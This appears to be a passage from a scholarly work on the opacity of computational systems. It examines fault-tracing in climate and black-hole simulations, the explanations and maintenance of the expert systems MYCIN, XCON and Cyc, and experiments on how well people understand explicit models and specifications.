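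Modules hide details, but those details may still be available. A programmer can usually open a square-root routine and read it, and not having to do so every time leaves more attention for the rest of the program. Newman recommends modules for this reason. He asks whether people can find and repair faults, while Durán and Formanek ask whether anyone can survey all the steps that justify a result. A well-structured program can make repair possible without making such a survey any more likely. Lenhard and Winsberg's claim is about faults, so the best test of it is which faults climate modellers have managed to trace.

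### What climate modellers have traced

Lenhard and Winsberg took their evidence from projects that compare many climate models. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project began in 1989, and its organisers hoped to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to particular parts of the model. In their review in the late 1990s, they conceded that some errors remained unexplained. Similar hopes in two later projects faded or were still unmet.

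O'Loughlin replies that such comparisons are a poor test of whether scientists understand any one model. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", that one must change only one thing at a time to learn about cause and effect. The 1989 project brought together 31 modelling groups whose models differed in many ways at once, so even if each group had understood its own model perfectly, they would have struggled to explain why the models disagreed.

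The project also led to 26 smaller studies of errors, some of them successful. In one, Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 models that implied the wrong flow of heat through the oceans. In much of the Southern Hemisphere, heat flowed towards the equator in some of the models, when it should have flowed towards the pole. They suspected that the models' clouds were the cause. When they replaced the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation with observed ones and recalculated the flow, the heat moved towards the pole.

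The same method would work on the invented model above. The two errors cancel in the total of 100 watts, but a separate measurement of the clouds would give 50 where the model has 47. Tuning hides errors from anyone who looks only at the totals used for tuning, but further observations can expose them. However, Gleckler's group identified clouds as the problem for the models in general, without examining each model to find out what was wrong with its cloud scheme.

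O’Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of understanding that scientists can have of a model:

- Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performs on a test.
- Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs.
- Component-level understanding is being able to identify a part of the model as the reason for a success or failure.

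They argue that climate scientists regularly achieve the third kind. One of their examples is CESM2, an American model that warmed too much in response to greenhouse gases. Standard simulations had not revealed the problem. Researchers discovered it when they simulated the last ice age and the model, unlike its predecessor, became unstable. Restoring the earlier scheme for cloud droplets and ice crystals made the model behave as expected, and modellers then found and corrected wrong values for particle concentrations.

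This is a clear case of tracing a fault from the behaviour of the whole model to particular numbers in one component. The discovery depended on someone being interested in ice ages, which was arguably luck, because the standard simulations did not show the instability.

Lenhard and Winsberg could still reply that the cloud scheme caused the problem only in combination with the rest of the model, and that nobody has measured how much it contributed. O'Loughlin objects that this reply would rule out any diagnosis. The payment engine shows why a diagnosis should not require such a measurement. Rules 311 and 402 release money to an impostor only when they act together. No experiment could show that rule 402 is 60% responsible, but an auditor can still see that changing it solves the problem.

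The evidence therefore refutes the claim that tracing errors in climate models is impossible, but supports the weaker claim that it is very difficult. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that the effects of interacting components do not simply add up, and that some properties of a whole model may resist complete explanation. They also say that nobody can know all of a modern climate model's code or follow its calculations as it runs. Newman is right that people can find faults without a full survey. The evidence gives less support to his stronger claim that good structure would remove the opacity, because the successful diagnoses needed hundreds of runs, outside observations or an unusual test.

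### Eleven tests for a black hole

In July 2026 Doboszewski and Elder published a study of simulations with a fault that their makers have not been able to locate. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world so that they work almost like a single telescope the size of the Earth. Its scientists have produced images of two giant black holes, M87\* in a distant galaxy and Sagittarius A\* at the centre of our own.

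The telescopes record only scattered samples of the incoming signal, and many different pictures fit the samples. Imaging algorithms fill the gaps with general assumptions, for example that the picture is fairly smooth. The scientists trust features that appear whichever algorithm they use, such as the ring, and ignore bright spots that appear with only some algorithms. They need simulations of the black hole only at the next stage, when they infer physical properties from the picture. These simulations represent hot, magnetised gas swirling around the hole.

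For Sagittarius A\*, the collaboration tested its simulations against eleven observed facts. Nine concern properties such as size and brightness, and two concern how quickly the source changes. None of the standard models passed all eleven tests, though two passed the first nine. The scientists then tried models with less common assumptions, such as gas supplied by the winds of nearby stars. Six of these passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the scientists repeated the simulations with longer runs.

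The collaboration thought that the models probably lacked some of the physics. It also thought that one of the eleven facts may have been measured or applied wrongly, or that the simulations may have predicted it badly for numerical reasons. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the models are opaque in the philosopher Eric Winsberg's sense, since the people who make and use them do not fully understand which features account for their successes and failures. For M87\*, by contrast, the scientists can identify a clear class of models that match the observations.

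There are two doubts about this diagnosis. First, some of the uncertainty comes from the observations, and even a full survey of every simulation run would not reveal whether an astronomer had measured the brightness wrongly. Second, simulations of M87\* match the data, but this does not mean that anyone understands why. By Winsberg's definition, they could be just as opaque as the others. Opacity is harder to ignore when a simulation fails, because the scientists then need to know what to change.

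### Why machine learning worries them less

The telescope's backlog of unanalysed data is growing, and machine-learning methods could analyse the data much faster than current methods. Nobody can follow how a large neural network reaches its output, but Doboszewski and Elder think this matters less than the trouble with Sagittarius A\*, provided people can check the output in another way.

One model case is a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. A group of 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and researchers used these to train a neural network. The network then flagged 2,487 more possible trails, of which the scientists confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because an expert could check the result by looking at the same image.

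The experts confirmed only about 68% of what the network found, so the catalogue's reliability depended on their review as well as on the network. Reviewing those images could not show how many trails the network had missed.

Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for relying on an opaque method:

1. Its training data are large and varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
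2. Its users keep track of any bias that their choices may introduce.
3. They test it in a domain that scientists have already explored by other means.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods or lines of evidence.

The first two conditions are always necessary. Together with the third, they are enough for familiar work, such as monitoring the same two black holes at the same resolution. In unfamiliar work, the third condition cannot hold, so the fourth must replace it.

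A cosmology project illustrates the first condition. Researchers trained a model to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another. It may have learned the peculiarities of one simulation program, which is hard to find out because the model is opaque.

PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced an image of M87\* about twice as sharp as the original, has difficulty meeting the fourth condition. Doboszewski and Elder do not consider its algorithm, which is not a neural network, especially opaque. But PRIMO learned what black holes look like from 30,720 simulated snapshots, and its users set the mass of the simulated black hole partly from the telescope's earlier analysis of the same data, so any agreement with the earlier results is not fully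 independent. The extra sharpness comes from the simulations, so Doboszewski and Elder do not regard conclusions from the finest details as reliable. For Sagittarius A\*, where no simulation passes all the tests, PRIMO would learn from examples that are probably all slightly wrong.

The third condition works only if people can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe three neural networks trained to imitate part of a climate model. The network with no physical laws imposed on it performed best in a climate like that of its training data, but it badly violated laws such as the conservation of energy. The other two did better in a climate 4°C warmer, which a test in the familiar climate alone would not have shown.

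### What a handful of cases can establish

A single successful diagnosis refutes the claim that diagnosis is impossible. Likewise, the simulations of Sagittarius A\* show that experts can have access to a program's rules and still not know why it fails. The problem also occurs outside science. Lenhard describes how the Red Bull Formula 1 team had trouble with its Renault engine in 2014 after a partial software update. The team knew that the software was responsible but could not trace the poor performance to any particular setting.

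It is much harder to say how often this happens. Lenhard and Winsberg found errors that scientists had not explained, and O'Loughlin found errors that they had, but each was looking for such cases. Several of the 26 studies that followed the 1989 comparison were successful, but that does not show what share of all the models' errors scientists have traced. Estimating that share would require a list of known errors compiled before anyone knew which ones scientists would explain. Even that list would omit errors that nobody has noticed because they cancel each other out.

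These cases also do not settle whether the opacity is avoidable. If Newman is right, people should find faults faster in a well-structured model than in a badly structured one that simulates the same things. Newman cites Pipitone and Easterbrook's 2012 comparison of three climate models as evidence that not all such models are as impenetrable as Lenhard and Winsberg suggest. But the comparison measured defect density, the number of known defects for a given amount of code. A low density may mean that the code is good or that its defects are hard to find.

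## Case studies of rule-based expert systems and Cyc

An expert system uses an inference engine to apply rules that come from specialists in some field. It ought to be easier to follow than a climate model, because each rule is a short sentence that another specialist can read and dispute. Researchers built several large expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, and some of the people who later had to explain, teach or maintain them recorded how much the readable rules helped.

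### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and choose antibiotics. It worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity, then checked each rule's conditions, either through further rules or by asking the doctor. Most conclusions had a certainty factor, a number up to 1, which meant the conclusion was definite.

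*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During a consultation, the program built a "history tree" with one node for each goal. Each node held the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried, and for each rule that failed, the condition that had failed. When a doctor typed WHY, the program moved up the tree to the goal that the current question served, and when the doctor typed HOW, it moved down to whatever had established a fact. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 basic functions and given each function an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into a sentence.

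In one sample consultation with MYCIN, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. The program displayed the reason, which was that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and listed its findings so far: the organism was gram-negative (a reaction to a laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, rule 37 would add strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) for another species.

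The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN replied that it needed the category for rule 3, which identifies the organism. The doctor then asked HOW it had reached its conclusion about the oxygen. MYCIN had used rule 27, with a certainty of 0.8. When asked the same about the stain, MYCIN cited the doctor's answer to question 11.

Doctors could also ask about things the program had not done. In another case, a doctor asked whether MYCIN had considered that the patient might be taking steroids, which weaken the immune system. MYCIN replied that rule 543 could have used this fact, but that it already "knew" the patient was not taking them. The doctor had earlier answered "no" when asked whether the patient was a compromised host, someone with weakened defences. From that answer, MYCIN used one rule to infer that the patient's immune system was not suppressed and another to infer that the patient had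 received no steroids, both with full certainty. It had never asked about steroids. A doctor who had forgotten a steroid prescription when answering the general question could discover the mistake this way only by thinking to ask about steroids.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a second program, GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a study first published in 1983, he reports that he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. A user who asked WHY could learn only what the program needed the information for, but a student was more likely to want to know why a rule was true.

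His best-known example is a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Anyone can read it, but its reason appears nowhere in the program. Clancey fills in the missing steps:

1. Tetracycline binds to growing bone.
2. This permanently discolours the child's teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. Doctors should therefore avoid the drug.

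A doctor who knows these steps also knows when to break the rule. If the infection could kill the child, the drug may be worth using even if it stains the child's teeth. MYCIN could not reach that conclusion, and neither could a student who had learned only the rule.

The age limit is just as hard to assess from the rule alone. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) gives the age as 7 instead of 8 when he recalls a 1975 essay he wrote about why the rule was so difficult to understand. Both versions are clear. Someone who knew how teeth develop could work out which was safer, but nobody could do so by rereading the rule.

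A single explicit step can be transparent for one purpose and opaque for another. If MYCIN rules out tetracycline for a six-year-old, a reader can confirm that it applied its rule correctly, which is all that Imbert's local transparency requires. But the reader cannot tell from that step whether the rule is right for this child. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example of a rule that recommends combining two antibiotics without mentioning that they work better together against certain severe infections.

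Knowing the reason for a rule also helps in cases that its writers did not foresee. Clancey describes an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally caught it. Freak winds had carried the organism there. A doctor who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of this, but MYCIN's rules could not produce the diagnosis.

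Writing the reasons down would help, but it is hard to say where to stop. One could expand each of the four steps above into smaller steps until the explanation reached the chemistry of bonding. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation connects with something familiar; for example, hardly anyone asks why black teeth are undesirable.

Feeling satisfied by an explanation is poor evidence that it is true, however. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the rule is still useful. By 1993 Clancey no longer thought that such explanations show a rule to be correct. He regarded them as after-the-fact rationales that help later readers see why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it.

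The programmers could not always have recorded the reasons for the rules by asking the experts. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing their usual steps.

### Conditions that look alike

Clancey also found that MYCIN's uniform format hid differences between the conditions within a rule. The rule about alcoholism has five conditions, and when all of them hold, it adds weak evidence for two kinds of bacteria.

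| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Sets the context, and makes the program settle this first |
| There is only circumstantial evidence | Sets the context |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Sets the context, and comes after the first condition on purpose |
| The patient is over 17 | Avoids asking about a child's drinking |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Provides the medical evidence |

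Only the last condition is a medical reason to suspect these bacteria. The age condition rests on the social assumption that children are not alcoholics, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim about how the disease affects different ages. The rule would also miss a sixteen-year-old who drinks heavily.

The certainty factors were misleading in a similar way. According to Clancey, the numbers in rules about causes generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. A dangerous but unlikely infection could therefore get a higher number than its probability alone would justify. A reader would naturally take 0.4 to mean something like a 40% chance, and could not tell from the number how much of it was due to the danger.

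The meanings of words in MYCIN's rules also shifted. "Significant" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory culture. MYCIN's performance did not suffer, because each rule still affected the right conclusions, but anyone who wanted to change a rule that used the word had to find out which meaning its author had intended.

These problems made the rules hard to revise. Clancey (1981) notes in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. When his team reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules and conditions were for.

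Clancey's team restored some of the lost structure with a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the stages of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that drinking weakens the patient's defences and can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain, but the explanation is much closer to what a student wants than the rule itself.

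NEOMYCIN separated medical knowledge from the strategy for using it. One of its general strategy rules was to pursue any unusual causes of a disease, which the program looked up in a separate classification of diseases. Students could then learn both the strategy and the facts. Clancey warned that this approach requires more work from experts, who have to classify their knowledge as well as state it.

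His evidence comes from close study of one program, so it cannot show how often readable rules omit the reasons behind them. But MYCIN's designers wanted it to be educational and its rules to be flexible enough for other uses, so the omissions did not result from indifference to explanation.

### XCON's growing rule base

MYCIN remained a research project, but XCON provides the clearest record of a large rule base in daily use. XCON checked orders for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose their own components, and a typical system had about 90, including cabinets and cables. Some orders combined parts that would not work together or left out essential ones. XCON added the missing parts and worked out where everything should go.

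John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the program, originally called R1, and DEC took it over in 1980. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* gives several early rule counts from inside the company. Kube-Dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned history, takes others from a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of DEC. The last figure in the table comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

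| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Kube-Dojo |
| 1980, on delivery to DEC | 750 | Polit |
| End of 1980 | 850 | Kube-Dojo |
| About a year after delivery | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | Kube-Dojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | Kube-Dojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The rules also kept changing, about half of them every year according to Soloway and colleagues. With 6,200 rules, that is roughly 60 changed rules a week. An auditor who read ten rules an hour for 40 hours a week would need more than 15 weeks to read them all, and by then DEC would have changed about 900.

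Much of this turnover came from changes in the products. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge in the system changed each year, so even a perfectly transparent rule base would have needed constant revision. But rules can keep changing even when their subject is stable. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites Paul Compton's report of an expert system that always seemed to need one more essential change.

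XCON's answers were still good enough in 1987, but Soloway and colleagues worried that the program was becoming harder to change. Wright likewise thinks the most serious drawback was the effort of keeping the rules up to date, valid and consistent with each other. To change a rule safely, maintainers have to foresee how it will combine with the others. They cannot tell this from reading the rules one at a time, partly because the result can depend on which rule acts first when several could.

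That task can grow much faster than the number of rules. A set of 250 rules contains about 31,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million, so a 25-fold increase in rules produces a more than 600-fold increase in pairs. Most pairs never interact, because many XCON rules begin with a condition that restricts them to one stage of the configuration. That helps a maintainer only as long as the stages remain clearly separated.

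Newcomers had particular trouble. DEC's first maintenance group was mostly engineers who were not experts in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott's team had used to write XCON. Polit reports that they needed about a year, and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the program themselves, although it had only about 1,000 rules by then. They spent some of that year learning the language, so the delay does not show exactly how opaque the rules were.

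DEC found out what the rules did by looking at their results. According to Kube-Dojo, six experts reviewed the program's configurations for 50 orders in late 1979, spending one to two hours on each. They found mistakes, the developers changed the rules, and the program processed the same orders again. The experts often failed to mention an exception when asked for rules, but noticed it immediately when they saw a faulty layout.

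Checking continued after XCON went into regular use, when staff who had once configured orders by hand reviewed the program's work and reported errors. Even after tens of thousands of orders, the possible configurations far outnumbered those anyone had seen. Readable rules helped the developers correct a fault once someone had spotted it, but people still had to look for faults in the output.

### DEC's redesign

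In response, DEC created a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. Wright explains that the program had become too complex for a single maintainer, so DEC divided the rules into modules. Newman recommends the same remedy for scientific software. Clancey's work on NEOMYCIN was similar, in that both teams reorganised working rules so that people could see what each group of rules was for.

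Soloway and colleagues assessed whether the new version could be easier to maintain while DEC was still writing it, so their study is evidence about the design more than about its results. A firmer test would compare how long maintainers took to make the same changes in both versions and how many new errors they introduced.

Menzies criticises the common assumption in this field that people can understand a program if they can watch it run. XCON supports his criticism. Its maintainers could run it on any customer order and read every rule it used, but still found it increasingly hard to change.

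### Cyc and the audited chain

Cyc is a much more ambitious attempt to reason from explicit statements. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers common sense, and its builders have written millions of assertions in a formal logical language. An inference engine derives answers from these assertions. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus propose this kind of system as a remedy for the unreliability of large language models. They argue that people can trust and interpret even a long argument because every step is available. People can also audit where the knowledge behind each step came from.

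The record of origins provides information that MYCIN did not. If the tetracycline rule cited a medical textbook, a reader could look up the reason for it and perhaps discover when it does not apply. But the record's usefulness depends on the source. If an assertion came from an expert's own judgement, the record would show whom to ask, but Clancey's experience suggests that the expert might not know the answer.

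A reader who accepts every assertion and inference in the chain supporting an answer has to accept the answer, and a reader who doubts the answer can look for the faulty step. Longer chains have more places for an error. If each assertion has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, a chain of 20 assertions has about an 82% chance of containing no false ones, and a chain of 100 has about a 37% chance. An audit therefore has to cover the whole chain, although real assertions are not independent and a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it is faulty.

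Most common-sense knowledge has exceptions, so a chain of reasonable assertions can still lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, a chain might conclude that a certain bird can fly because birds generally can, but leave out the fact that the bird is a penguin. A program can reduce this risk by also looking for arguments against its answer and displaying them, but the reader then depends on how thoroughly it searched.

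The chain is least informative about conclusions that the system did not reach. When Cyc fails to derive a statement, the statement may be false, an assertion may be missing, or the engine may have stopped searching too soon. MYCIN could often explain an omission because it tried all the relevant rules and recorded which condition had failed. A system with a richer language cannot always do the same. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises. The result also applies to Cyc's language, which is more expressive. In first-order logic, a long enough search can find a proof of any statement that follows from the premises, but the search may never end if the statement does not follow.

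Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the related problem that an inference engine for such an expressive language is normally much too slow, and explain that Cyc has ways around this. A reader can check an answer without understanding those methods, because the chain of inference doesn't depend on them. But the reader would need to know where the engine searched to tell whether it would have found an objection.

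Auditing one chain also reveals little about the next query. Twenty assertions are 0.002% of a million, and a slightly different question may draw on an entirely different set. The audit is still useful because correcting a false assertion improves every later answer that would have relied on it. But the correction can also have unwelcome effects, as in a tuned climate model, if someone has since added other assertions to compensate for the error.

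Lenat created Cyc and led its development for decades, so he knew the system he was defending better than anyone and had the most invested in it. His argument shows that an auditor would have a definite chain of reasoning to check. How often auditors catch a wrong answer by reading its chain is an empirical question that depends on how well people follow explicit reasoning.

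## Experiments on how well people understand fully explicit systems

In the 1980s researchers studied how well a chess expert could master an endgame that a computer had completely solved. The computer scientist Ken Thompson had computed a table for the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. The table gives the best move in each of about 250 million positions, and the longest win takes 66 moves. Anyone can look up any entry, but reading them all at one per second, without sleeping, would take almost eight years.

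### An expert and a complete chess table

The expert was John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call the world's foremost endgame scholar. He studied the ending and later took a test on it. His results showed at least partial mastery, but he could not master the whole ending.

So a complete and explicit table of the best moves can exist while even a leading specialist has not mastered the ending. The study of one person cannot show how much such a table helps a learner. That would require comparing experts who practised with the table to similar experts who practised without it.

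A table of best moves would probably be a poor teaching tool because, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, each entry gives an instruction without the reason for it. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted programs that would find the missing concepts, and they turned to an even harder ending, two bishops against a queen. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of maximum length and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments. The researchers thought the complexity of the problem had awed the others, although those grandmasters may have had other reasons.

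Nobody could validate the table for this ending by reading it, either. The only method the researchers knew was to build another table from scratch and compare the two.

### Misreading a few lines of code

A chess expert can expect to read a single entry in such a table correctly, but programmers sometimes misread a single line of code. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) collected tiny patterns, which they call "atoms of confusion", from code known to be confusing and tested them on 73 participants. They paired each pattern with a plainer fragment that computes the same thing, so any difference in errors must come from how the code is written. The experiment showed that very small patterns cause people to misjudge what a program does.

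One such pattern is the implicit conversion of one type of number into another. In the C language, storing 2.9 in a whole-number variable gives 2, although the line contains no explicit instruction to drop the fraction.

Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the experiment in Java with 132 computer science students. For some of the patterns, the students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake than with the plainer code. Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, searched 14 popular C and C++ projects and found that 15 known types of confusing pattern occur millions of times in programs such as the Linux kernel.

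These error rates are not typical of code in general, because the researchers chose fragments they expected to confuse people. The fragments also lacked the surrounding program, which might have given readers clues. But the experiments show that local transparency does not guarantee understanding, since a competent person can inspect a fully visible step and still get it wrong.

Small error rates matter when the trace is long. If a clerk has a 1% chance of misreading each step, independently of the others, the chance of reading the payment engine's longest possible trace of 500 steps without a mistake is less than 1%. Most mistakes would do no harm because the misread step would contain no fault. A second clerk could check the trace, but this would help only to a limited extent because both clerks are likely to misread a confusing pattern in the same way.

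### Working out an answer by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people could carry out a whole computation. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said that they had really tried. Each person worked with three models that turn a few numbers into a yes or a no:

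- a decision tree
- a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares a function of the total with a threshold
- a very small neural network

For the logistic regression and the neural network, the participants filled in a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. The participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time on either task.

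| Model | Correct output | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

If everyone who could not work out the answer guessed, a score of 77% means that only about 54% of people worked it out. The same calculation gives about 7% for "what if" questions about the neural network, and Slack and colleagues could not distinguish the score on those questions from chance.

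The participants were members of the public who were paid $3.50, and some may not have understood the worksheet. A trained clerk would surely do better. The models were also tiny, with at most five inputs. The researchers had planned to use ten, but a pilot study showed that this would take people too long. Even with the smaller models, some participants needed more than half an hour to run a neural network once.

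People spent much less time on the changed input than on the original. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reasoning about the change instead of repeating the whole calculation, although it could also mean that more of them guessed. The task tested only one of the two harder abilities on Beisbart's list, inferring a new outcome from changed causes, because participants never had to say which change would turn a "no" into a "yes".

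Explanations can help people answer such questions. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports more than 2,100 responses from people who tried to predict a model's output before and after seeing explanations of its behaviour. For data in tables, the LIME method improved both their predictions and their answers to "what if" questions. LIME explains a single output by approximating the model near that case with a much simpler one, rather than giving a full account of the model's steps.

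### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

An explicit model can also be wrong about the world. Many people hope that showing users how a model works will help them notice its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018; conference version 2021).

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Half of each group saw the formula, and half saw only its output. The two models gave the same rounded prices for almost all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from what participants saw.

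The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who had to guess each of the model's prices before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed clearly best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants with the simple formula followed their model's prices no more closely than participants with the eight-feature model and no formula. Both groups would have made better estimates if they had accepted their model's prices.

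The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model.

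Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then tried to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the odd price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match ordinary American ones | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

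The researchers suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange combination of rooms. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because a warning removed the disadvantage. The third also fits, since people who had already priced the apartment themselves had probably noticed the bathrooms. But the third experiment also changed the number on the screen that could influence people's final estimate, from their guess of the model's price to their own earlier price. The fourth experiment removed this influence, and the disadvantage remained when people weren't warned, which makes overload the more plausible cause.

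The formula contained everything a person needed to predict the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from it how much weight the model gave to bathrooms and invented an apartment that would exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. The same formula helped specialists who were looking for a weakness but distracted members of the public who were pricing one apartment after another. An auditor who reads an inference engine's rules to find flaws in them is more like the researchers than their participants.

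The results show that a person can become better at predicting a model without becoming better at catching its errors. They come from one kind of model and one task, and the participants had little at stake, so they do not show that readable models are harmful in general.

### Judging every plan that the rules allow

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can judge what a system would do in all cases, which none of the tasks so far required. Engineers use signal temporal logic, or STL, to write exact conditions on how a robot may behave over time, for example that it must always stay out of one area and eventually reach another. Siu and his colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such specifications are easy for people to interpret, none of which had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

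They asked 62 adults to imagine a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The team wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home without meeting an opponent, and the opponents never move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification, and had to choose one of three answers:

- every plan that satisfies the specification wins
- no plan can satisfy it
- some plan satisfies it but loses

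An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the specification requires the robot to be at the flag at some time in the first ten steps and at home at some time in the first twenty. If the robot starts at home, it has already met the second requirement, so it can satisfy the specification without winning by walking to the flag and staying there forever. Most people will instead imagine the robot fetching the flag and going home, which wins.

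On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half the specifications in the full set of 60 were valid, so a person who always answered "every plan wins" could expect to score about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid, and they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

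This is the most worrying kind of error for safety, because people missed the cases that a check is supposed to find. The clerk who read rule 402 and thought of honest government bodies would have made the same mistake.

Expertise helped only a little. The thirteen participants familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, tended to score higher, but their scores varied widely, and they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred to have the symbols translated into English, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy, so the difficulty was not just the notation.

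The specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols), and the participants had only brief training for an unfamiliar task. Professional engineers checking their own system would know it better, have more time, and usually have software that can search for a losing plan. The study therefore measures what people can judge by reading alone, and the claim that specifications are "interpretable" seems to imply that reading is enough.

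Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, in which students work through problems instead of only reading about them. The title of their paper, a follow-up also called *STL*, continues "Still Tricky Logic" and adds "even when showing your work".

### One plan or all plans

Judging a single run appears to be easier than judging all possible runs. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2023 study by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers judged whether one trace satisfied a formula in a related logic. These participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants. However, they all already knew the logic and had only two possible answers, so the difference cannot be attributed solely to judging one run instead of all of them. Like the capture-the-flag participants, they had more trouble when the right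 answer was "no".

Recognising the symbols is easier still. In a 2014 study of Z, another specification language, students on a formal specification course identified symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

The experiments differ mainly in how much a person has to take into account at once.

| Task | What the person must consider | Study | Result |
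|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a step | A few lines of code | Gopstein and colleagues | Small patterns caused misreadings |
| Finding an output | Every step for one input | Slack and colleagues | 60–77% correct, with 50% expected from guessing |
| Answering "what if" | The effect of one changed input | Slack and colleagues | 54–77% correct, with 50% expected from guessing |
| Noticing a wrong output | The model and the world it describes | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Seeing the formula did not help, and often hurt |
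| Judging all runs | Every plan that the rules allow | Siu and colleagues | 45% correct, with about 50% for always approving |

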